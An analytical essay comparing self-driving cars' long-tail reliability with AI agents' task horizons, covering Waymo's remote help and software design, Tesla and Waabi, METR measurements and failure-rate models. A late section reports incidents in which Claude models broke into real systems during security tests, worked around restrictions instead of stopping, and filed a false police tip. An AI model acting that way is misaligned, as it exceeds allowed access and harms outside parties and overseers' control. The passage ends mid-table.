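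Roadside help gets less attention, though it may burden other people more. Maxwell reports that San Francisco police often have to help with stalled robotaxis, and that officials in Austin said Waymos had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March. Waymo pays its remote agents, but cities pay for the time their police and firefighters spend moving its cars.

### How many agents there are, and how often cars call them

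Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. Agents take the next request from a shared queue rather than watching particular cars.

These figures limit how much help the cars can be getting. At the time, Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, which is about 200,000 hours of driving at an average of 20 miles an hour. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Even if they worked without pause, each helping one car at a time, they could cover only about 6% of the driving time. Waymo therefore can't have a hidden driver for each car.

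But the cars could still be getting help often, because each answer may be short. Waymo says the average request takes "a matter of seconds". If agents spend a fifth of their time answering, they help once every 14 miles if an answer takes 30 seconds, and about once every five miles if it takes ten. Depending on how busy the agents are, the same staff could be answering a request every few miles or every few hundred miles, so the number of agents does not settle the dispute between Brooks and his critics about how often people step in.

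Waymo knows how often its cars request help but will not publish the rate. In its letter, it says that requests per mile have fallen "materially" and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. It treats the rate as a trade secret, along with the ratio of agents to cars at different times and the share of requests in which a person changes the car's plan. Waymo says competitors could use these figures to judge its engineering progress, but they would also help anyone else trying to judge it. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene.

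### Hidden dependence or sound design

Markey's office thinks frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. If a car needs people's help every day to identify what is around it, those people deserve some of the credit for its good safety record. Brooks gives Waymo only partial credit for a similar reason. The companies reply that a well-designed machine should request help when it is unsure. On this view, an agent who occasionally answers a question isn't secretly driving the car, just as a dispatcher who tells a taxi driver about a closed road isn't driving the taxi.

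One way to judge between these views is to look at what happens when nobody answers a vehicle's request for help. Interiano says an Aurora truck should remain safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with their agents. But in the San Francisco blackout, some cars whose requests went unanswered stayed at the junction and added to the traffic jam. Those cars needed people's help to keep traffic moving, even if they didn't need it to avoid a crash.

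During the blackout, cars requested help more often than their agents could answer. A car that drives past a ramp-closure sign has apparently not detected a problem, so it doesn't request help. More agents would have helped in the blackout but not with the missed sign, which is closer to what Marcus means by a failure on outliers.

The available evidence fits the companies' account on ordinary days, when a small staff supports a large fleet that crashes much less than human drivers do. Their account is weaker when many cars need help at once or when a car makes a mistake it doesn't detect. The evidence doesn't show how much of the long tail of rare situations the software has learned to handle. If requests for help per mile keep falling as Waymo enters unfamiliar cities, the software is taking over more of the work, as Karpathy would expect. If they level off, people will have to keep handling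 the situations the software can't learn, and staff numbers will have to grow with the fleet.

California's April 2026 rules may make this easier to check. They set standards for remote staff and require broader data reporting, according to Sierra Daily News. But the public may not see everything regulators receive. When Waymo released its blackout figures in January, three weeks after refusing to give them at a public conference, it said it still claimed confidentiality for its regular quarterly data on stopped cars.

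## Whether deep learning is what made robotaxis work

Waymo's safety record counts against Marcus only if learning produced it. He wants hybrid systems that reason with explicit rules, so if hand-written rules are essential to Waymo's cars, their success supports him. Outsiders cannot inspect the software, but Waymo has described it in some detail, most recently in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, an August 2026 article by Srikanth Thirumalai.

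### One decision, from sensors to brakes

Suppose a Waymo is approaching a stopped bus, and a woman is about to walk around it into the car's path. Thirumalai showed a recording of a case like this at a conference in 2025. In some of his recordings, lidar had picked up people about to enter the road when the cameras had not, according to Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*. The August article and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describe how the software handles such a scene:

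1. The sensors measure the street. Lidar gives shapes and distances, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speeds and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.
2. A detailed map, which Waymo made beforehand, supplies the permanent layout of the road. The car's computer can then concentrate on whatever is moving or new, such as a temporary stop sign.
3. A network called the sensor fusion encoder combines the readings over time. It produces a list of objects, including the bus and the woman, along with embeddings, which are long strings of numbers that carry details the list leaves out.
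4. A vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, examines the camera images for anything strange about the scene. Here it would have little to add.
5. A network called the world decoder predicts what the woman and the other road users will do, and proposes a path for the car.
6. A separate validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks it if it breaks a limit or risks a collision.

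Waymo can train the networks in steps 3 to 5 together, so that training uses an error in the proposed path to adjust even the weights that detect pedestrians. Engineers train end-to-end systems the same way. Waymo's design differs mainly in keeping a readable list of objects in the middle and a check at the end.

| Part | What comes from learning | What engineers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Nothing | To use lidar and radar as well as cameras |
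| Map | AI software keeps it up to date | To have a map at all |
| Encoder and decoder | How to recognise objects, predict traffic and choose a path | The division into parts and the list of objects |
| Vision-language model | General knowledge of the world | That it only advises |
| Validation layer | Some of the checking | The limits and laws that a path must respect |

The networks in Waymo's cars are smaller "student" networks trained to reproduce the output of very large "teacher" networks, which are too slow to run in a moving car. This weakens Patel's point that a car's network has to be small, because a small network can learn some of what a large one has learned.

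### The checking layer

The validation layer looks like the best evidence for Marcus's view. He asked for a general rule against running into big things, and part of the layer's purpose is to enforce one. Waymo calls the layer "non-negotiable" for expanding its driverless service safely.

But Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based". The limits are fixed, but the layer applies them with the help of reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". Waymo doesn't explain how much of the layer is ordinary code and how much is a network, or say how often the layer blocks a path. Knowing how often would help settle the argument, because the networks are doing nearly all of the driving if the layer blocks a path once in a million miles, but Waymo depends heavily on the layer if that happens every few miles.

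An imperfect check can still add a lot of safety. Suppose the networks propose a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles and the layer misses one dangerous path in 100. A dangerous path then gets through once every 10 million miles. This assumes that the networks and the layer make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true if both rely on the same picture of the street. The layer did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses or entering closed freeway lanes, perhaps because the cars did not recognise that the rules applied.

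### From many small models to fewer large ones

In its early years, Waymo used many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for noticing when a light turned green. The August article calls this design "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Waymo has gradually replaced it with a few large networks, which let the data "rather than brittle human priors" determine what matters. Waymo says it now benefits from the same scaling laws that improved language models.

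This supports the defenders of deep learning, but the article then rejects pure end-to-end systems because engineers cannot easily tell how one reached a decision. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried such systems and that they were "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He added that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car cannot reload the page after a mistake. The same worry applies to Waymo's own validation layer, to the extent that it is a learned model.

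Axios gives no figures for these trials. Waymo's best-known published experiment is EMMA, a version of Google's Gemini model that takes camera images, a route instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent movements, and outputs the points the car should drive through. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, present its results on academic tests as competitive. According to Mathews, its drawbacks are that it needs a lot of computing power, can handle only a few images at a time and does not use lidar or radar. An end-to-end network could in principle use lidar, so the weaknesses of this one research model do not show that the whole approach is unsafe.

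Waymo's admission that large learned networks work better than hand-designed modules is more credible than its case against end-to-end systems. The case against end-to-end systems protects Waymo's head start, while the company gains less from the admission because it agrees with what rivals have been saying. Waymo may still have made the admission partly to look up to date.

### Scaling laws for driving

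Some of the evidence behind the scaling claim is public. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks at Waymo. Each network received the last five seconds of a traffic scene and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The researchers represented movement as a series of small steps from a fixed vocabulary, as language models represent text as a series of tokens.

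The training data covered 5.6 million miles and roughly 450,000 hours, all with a person driving. The networks had between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, and the largest computing budget was more than 100 times the smallest. Prediction error fell roughly as a power of the computing used. With ten times as much computing, the best network was about four times as large and trained on nearly three times as many examples. For the same amount of computing, the best driving network was about a fiftieth the size of the best language model and needed more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a network needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

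A network that predicts recorded traffic well may still drive badly, because its own small errors can put it in positions that no human driver got into. The researchers also let the networks drive in 30-second simulated scenes, chosen to be interesting and varied, in which some of the other vehicles reacted. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or travelled much further or less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as the amount of computation used in training rose.

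This is evidence against the claim that more data and larger networks stop helping, but the curves did bend. Baniodeh and colleagues got a better fit with the formula *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *L*∞, in which *C* is the computing used, *b* is negative and *L*∞ is a floor that no amount of computing can get below. Some floor is inevitable in predicting traffic, because even a perfect network cannot predict which way an undecided driver will turn, but the researchers think the bend is more likely to come from limited data, overlapping examples and simplified inputs. The failure count has a floor too, but it is not a minimum crash rate, because a car that drives safely but more slowly than the human driver also counts as a failure.

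Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their range of computing budgets was too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance. Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), omits that warning and says developers can "begin to know with certainty" that better data and models will improve performance. The blog post *Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up* cites the result to support the claim that "deep learning is ready for the real world".

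The study does not support a conclusion that strong. Its networks received a description of each scene that already included the position and speed of every road user, so it did not test whether a network can recognize an overturned trailer. Average performance over many scenes can also improve without any improvement on the rarest ones.

Networks trained only on the movements of other road users could also predict how Waymo's own cars would move. Ten miles of data on another vehicle helped as much as two or three miles of data on Waymo's own driving. All the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so the other vehicles were on the same streets at the same times, which probably made the transfer easier.

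### Rare events on demand

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator called the Waymo World Model. Most driving simulators learn only from a company's own recordings and have trouble with situations its fleet has not encountered. Waymo instead started from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a huge variety of videos to generate scenes a user can move through. Waymo then trained the model further to produce matching lidar data, because its cars use lidar as well as cameras.

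Engineers can change what the car does in a simulation, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also move the other vehicles, alter the road, reset the traffic lights or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples of described scenes include a tornado, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur and a broken-down truck that blocks the road facing the wrong way. The simulator can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded at the same place.

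If this works, learning will have supplied much of the general knowledge that Marcus said cars lacked. Waymo didn't have to film an elephant on a street or program how one looks to a lidar. But the announcement includes no measurements of how much the simulated events improve real driving, or of how realistically a generated elephant behaves.

One of Waymo's simulated examples was a flooded suburban street, but its cars still drove into real floods that spring. Waymo has not said whether it had used flood scenes in training, so this is not a clean test of the simulator. It does show that a company can be able to simulate a rare event without having taught its cars to handle it.

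### Models that interpret strange scenes

Even good simulation will miss some situations, so Waymo also gives its cars a model with broad knowledge of the world. In an example from Vanhoucke's slides, such a model is asked whether a driver can park in a particular spot on a Wednesday at 4 p.m., and it answers that parking is allowed for up to an hour.

Waymo trained a vision-language model for driving with Gemini and adapted it to its own data. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle with a clear lane beside it. The car's other networks might register the lane as free and steer the car past the fire. The vision-language model can recognise the danger and signal that the car should turn around or take another route. According to a diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), the model can also produce text that explains its reading of a scene.

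Waymo differs most clearly from Marcus's proposal in its approach to slow reasoning. Both draw on Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking, and both use a neural network for fast recognition. For slow reasoning, Marcus wants a system of explicit rules, whereas Waymo uses another neural network with more general knowledge. Waymo relies on this second network for the unusual scenes that Marcus considers hardest for learned systems.

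However, Waymo says the model is too slow to control a car and has a poor sense of space, so it only provides "hints" to the faster networks. It might help a car decide what to do about a fire 100 metres ahead, but it would have been too slow to help the Cruise car when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into its path.

It also cannot make every unusual scene easy to handle. The August article gave a police officer's hand signals as an example of what these models help a car understand. Three months later, Waymo issued its recall over police directing traffic, although the car in that case had at first followed the officer's directions.

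### The bet on end-to-end learning

Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian trucking company Waabi are betting on end-to-end systems. Waymo's history is a good argument for them, because Waymo improved its software by replacing hand-designed parts with learned ones and may replace the remaining parts too. Tesla also saves the cost of lidar, which Musk called "a fool's errand" in 2019.

A system that needs no detailed map can also learn almost anywhere. 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* that Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised driving system at the end of September. That is hundreds of times the number of cars in Waymo's fleet, so Tesla's customers must encounter far more rare events. Waymo replies that people at the wheel correct problems before anyone notices them, and that only driverless miles show how the software performs on its own.

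Waabi has reported the most interesting results on unfamiliar conditions. In June it said that its software had moved to a new Volvo truck without retraining or added data (Roberts, *Waabi, Volvo Claim Breakthrough in Scaling Autonomous Trucking*, 2026). In September it said that a truck had driven 300 miles on a route for which it had no prior training or simulation (Forbes Italia, *Il camion di questa azienda canadese guida da solo su strade sconosciute*, 2026). The clearest evidence against Marcus would be a learned system that drives safely where it has no training data, and this comes close. But a truck that needed help once every 1,000 miles would still complete a 300-mile trip without help about 74% of the time. Highways also resemble one another more than city streets do.

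Waabi's software now drives trucks that carry customers' freight in Texas, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026). Nichols reported in December that the trucks were making deliveries for the AI infrastructure company Crusoe (*Waabi's autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas*, 2026). These trips may not be driverless. In September, Waabi's chief operating officer expected deployment by 2027, once Volvo finished validating the truck (Nichols, *Waabi COO says company's autonomous trucks are ready for deployment*, 2026).

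Wayve is further behind on this measure. It began carrying Uber passengers in London on 3 September (Wayve, 2026), but a licensed driver stays at the wheel (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). The one-year trial allows up to 15 cars.

Only Tesla has a substantial driverless record, and it is growing fast:

| Date in 2026 | Miles that Tesla reported | Source |
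|---|---|---|
| July | More than 380,000 unsupervised | Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* |
| Early September | 1 million unsupervised | Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* |
| End of September | About 2 million unsupervised | 苏 |
| 2 December | More than 10 million "autonomous" | Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* |

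Kothari points out that the December total may include supervised miles. To drive 8 million unsupervised miles in the nine weeks after September, Tesla would have had to average nearly 900,000 a week, more than three times its September pace. The fleet of 1,300 cars that Kothari cites could do that, but Tesla's change of wording is a reason for caution.

Two million miles are too few to compare Tesla's cars with Waymo's. Over that distance, human drivers in Waymo's five main cities would average between four and 13 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars would average one or two. A record with no injury crashes would therefore suggest that Tesla's cars were safer than the average driver, but it could not show that they were as safe as Waymo's.

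The evidence on Tesla's crashes is mixed. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, crashed eight times in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four crashes happened at about 5 miles an hour or less while the cars were operating as driverless taxis, and the two that caused injuries happened during tests with a driver aboard, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The Tesla critic Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues from federal reports that the company's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its mileage, and counts five interventions by remote operators.

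In October, Tesla promised its customers unsupervised driving for the following year (Lambert 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

### What each side can claim

Defenders of deep learning can credit it with most of what a Waymo does. Learned networks recognise objects, predict traffic and propose the car's path, and Waymo has relied on them more as its service has grown. The critics' weakest claim is that learning plays a minor part in a mostly hand-written system, which is false if Waymo's description of its software is even roughly accurate.

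Marcus can still claim that Waymo, the company with the best safety record, doesn't rely on its networks alone. It checks every path against limits it set in advance, as he would have advised. But these limits only block bad decisions, which is a much smaller role than he wants rules to have. Lidar doesn't support his theory either, because it gives the networks better information and would help a hand-written program just as much.

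Nobody outside Waymo can tell how much each part contributes. Measuring this would require testing the same cars with the map, the lidar or the validation layer removed, and Waymo has published no such comparison of crash rates. Thirumalai told Axios that the cars' view of the road was much worse without some of the sensors, but he did not say how many more crashes this would cause.

Tesla is running a rough version of the experiment by leaving out lidar. If it drove 50 million unsupervised miles on similar streets at Waymo's injury rate, it would have about 34 injury crashes, enough to estimate its rate to within roughly a third. A result close to Waymo's would show that lidar is unnecessary and that Waymo had overstated the case for its own design. Thirumalai told Mathews in 2025 that he would welcome it if another company matched Waymo's safety at the same scale with a different system.

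## Whether language models and agents face the same long tail

If agents develop as self-driving cars did, they will give impressive demonstrations, keep failing in rare situations despite repeated updates, and need supervision for years. Both sides of the dispute expect impressive demonstrations, so these can't show which side is right. The other two predictions depend on how often agents fail, and researchers now have about two years of data on that.

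### The length of task an agent can complete

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled programmers and security specialists to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An agent attempts each task six times, and the researchers fit a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

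*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later it had reached 12 hours, and she thought her forecast much too conservative. METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models' horizon in those results is about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months.

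| Model | When METR published the result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The individual figures are rough. For Opus 4.6 the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long people would need for them. It added longer tasks for the November update. The growth rate is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

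Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it can't explain the later growth, which was faster even though the tasks were harder.

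### Driving on the same scale

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) put Tesla's driving software on the same scale as language models. It took the average distance between disengagements from a website that collects reports from Tesla owners, and converted it into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. If a car fails at a constant rate, its 50% horizon is the average time between failures multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69.

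Suppose a Tesla goes 300 miles between disengagements, with half of those miles in cities. That takes seven and a half hours, so its horizon is a little over five hours. The best coding agent METR had measured at the start of 2026 also had a five-hour horizon, but a car with that horizon needs a person at the wheel. American drivers average about 553,000 miles between crashes, which is a horizon of nearly 10,000 hours. The two driving figures are not strictly comparable, because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash, but they show how much more reliability driving demands.

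The growth rates differ too. Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, while horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions doubled every two to six months. If agents keep improving several times as fast as Tesla's cars did, the cars' long delay is a poor guide to how long agents will take.

But driving was also the only domain that METR measured in ordinary use. The others were all benchmarks, which developers can run easily and score automatically, so they can train models to do well on similar tasks. The contrast could therefore reflect the difference between benchmarks and ordinary use as much as the difference between language and driving. METR also cautions that Tesla owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work, and that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but does not publish the data needed for a comparison.

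In early 2025, agents that operate a computer through its screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those of agents that write code, although their horizons were growing about as fast. In a sample of failures from one benchmark, more than 75% included inaccurate mouse clicks. Often the agent had a sensible plan but clicked in the wrong place.

### From half the time to nearly always

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a way to calculate the length of task an agent can complete at a higher success rate. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. The probability of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the half-life is the 50% horizon, the length at which the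 agent succeeds half the time. An agent with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*).

With a horizon *h* of 10 hours, the agent has a 25% chance of completing a 20-hour task, because it has a 50% chance of getting through each 10-hour half. To succeed with probability *p*, it must keep to tasks no longer than *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5, which is 3.2 hours for 80%, 9 minutes for 99% and 52 seconds for 99.9%. This pattern would arise if a task consisted of many steps and failing any one of them usually ruined the whole task.

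Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the one METR used, with one adjustable number instead of two. It slightly overestimated success on short tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, while the curve predicts 0.32. The curve did not fit human performance well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

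Hamilton (2026) then tried a curve in which the failure rate can change during the task, so that the chance of success is 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*). If *k* is 1, this is Ord's model. If *k* is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model. This convinced Ord, who in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the constant rate and put the typical *k* at about 0.6. The table applies the three curves to an agent with a 10-hour horizon, using typical values for each.

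| | Constant failure rate | METR's curve | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 23% | 20% |

Ord's first model was therefore too pessimistic about long tasks and too optimistic about short ones. The data don't show which of the other two curves is more accurate, since each was the better fit for seven of Hamilton's 14 language models. Ord estimates that the two curves can differ twentyfold at a 99% success rate.

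Neither curve is very reliable that far from the data. With Hamilton's value of *k* for people, 0.37, the same formula implies that a person with a 10-hour horizon would fail one in a hundred tasks that should take 0.4 seconds, which is absurd as a measure of competence. A falling failure rate also doesn't prove that agents recover from their mistakes. Ord had pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, because most of the attempts that last a long time are at easy tasks.

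These models also give a rough speed for Karpathy's march of nines. If the failure rate is constant, adding a nine of reliability on short tasks of a given length requires a horizon ten times as long, which is 3.3 doublings. That would take agents a year at one doubling every 3.6 months, and Tesla five and a half years at one every 20 months. If *k* = 0.6, adding a nine requires 5.5 doublings, which would take agents about 20 months.

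This assumes that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. METR expects it to, because the trends at 50% and 80% are so similar, but has not measured it. Doing so would take many more tasks, all very short. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. RAND found the same difficulty with traffic deaths.

### The same task, attempted again

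An agent that succeeds 60% of the time might have a 60% chance of success on every task, or it might always succeed on six tasks in ten and always fail on the rest. With experience, a user can predict the second agent's failures but not the first's. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2026), Princeton researchers including Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a single success rate hides such differences. They measured whether agents behave consistently from run to run, withstand small changes in their instructions or surroundings, fail predictably, and avoid severe mistakes. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in these respects.

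This is close to what the driving analogy predicts, but the study came out in February, so it doesn't cover the models of late 2026.

METR's data suggest that both kinds of failure are common. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failing a task every time looks more like the blind spot Marcus describes than a random slip. But later models have horizons many times longer than GPT-5's, so they must be able to do many of the tasks it always failed.

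### What a reliable check is worth

The difference between random and systematic failures matters most when an agent can try again. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tries and a checker catches every error. The chance that ten independent tries all fail is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Retrying thus raises the success rate to about 99.99% without any improvement in the agent.

Retries help much less if some failures are systematic. Given GPT-5's pattern, if it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, one try per task would succeed on 50% of all tasks. Ten tries would raise that to only 67%, because retrying doesn't help with the third that it always fails. At least the checker shows which tasks those are, so a person or another model can take them over.

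An imperfect checker also limits how reliable the agent can be. If the checker accepts one in every 100 wrong answers, about 0.7% of the answers that the agent in the first example delivers will be wrong. If it accepts one in every ten, about 6% will be wrong. More tries don't reduce these shares, so greater reliability requires a better checker or a better agent.

An agent writing a program can run it and see what happens, but a car can't undo a crash and try again. Waymo's check on a planned path also depends on how accurately the car perceives the street.

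### Proofs and a rewritten program

Mathematics has the best checkers, because a proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *Why would you ruin your career?* in Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours in September 2026. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The next month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and the result came with a proof in Lean, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

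Nobody had solved these problems before, so no solution was in the training data. Solving them is strong evidence that learned systems can handle more than what closely resembles their examples, but much weaker evidence that they are reliable. When 10,000 agents work on one problem, nearly all of their attempts can fail as long as one line of work succeeds and the checker recognises it. A robotaxi company needs thousands of cars to all succeed at once.

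Neural networks found the arguments here, and Lean's rules only confirmed them. Marcus could point out that Lean is the kind of symbolic system he recommends, but he wanted such a system to do the reasoning.

Software can come close to these conditions. Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript tool Bun, wrote in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he moved about 535,000 lines of code from another programming language to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. A port is a good job for an agent because engineers can check the new program against the old one, which they can't do when designing a new product. They can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate any difference, and Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of memory error before the program runs.

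Formal proofs can cover the rare cases that tests miss. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One result shows that certain single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Within those limits, the proof covers the whole long tail, which no number of test miles could do for a car. It guarantees nothing outside those limits, such as on larger inputs or for other kinds of error.

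### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents have done worse where nothing checked an action before it took effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

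This resembles an edge case on the road. The situation was not the one the model had been led to expect, and the model carried on despite evidence of the difference. Although people caused the mix-up, a driver is also supposed to notice when people have left confusing signs at a construction site.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported a broader set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Robotaxis, by contrast, are meant to stop and request help when they are unsure.

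In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to coverage in Fortune and The Business Times. Retrying does not help in a case like this, because a correct second action does not remove the false tip, and an unnoticed mistake does not trigger a retry.

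Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents, or compare it with Waymo's, without knowing how many actions Claude took on live websites. But the incidents show that models capable of very difficult work still make mistakes a careful person would avoid.

### Work without an answer key

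Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. It needs a score for each attempt, and a computer can score a proof or a program far more easily than a choice of research direction.

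METR's November update provides some evidence for the chasm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks are a small sample, and a gap at one moment does not show that it is growing.

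Tests on real work give similar results. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two led its index of AI capabilities.

OpenAI has measured agents on its own researchers' work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. A follow-up post in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gave more detail on the weaknesses. According to a summary by Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded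 on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model. Code is usually easier to check than research judgement, so the division between verifiable and open-ended work does not fully explain these results.

The writer Ramez Naam compared these internal figures with METR's trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He extrapolated the trend to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. When he compared the same models on both measures, the gap shrank to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

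If agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks, as OpenAI reports, their 50% horizon is probably around two hours, roughly ten times the 80% horizon OpenAI found. In METR's original tests the ratio was about five. The success rate on real work thus seems to start lower than in METR's tests but fall more slowly as tasks get longer, with many failures on tasks that should be quick, as critics of deep learning would expect.

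A less damaging explanation is that some requests at work are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests were like that, an agent that completed 94% of the others would still complete only about 80% of the total. Giving employees the same requests would show how much of the gap this explains.

### Which agent work resembles driving

Driving is hard to automate because a mistake takes effect at once and may be permanent. Agent work varies in both respects, so the same model can face this difficulty in one job and not in another.

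| Work | Check before it takes effect | If a mistake gets through | Resemblance to driving |
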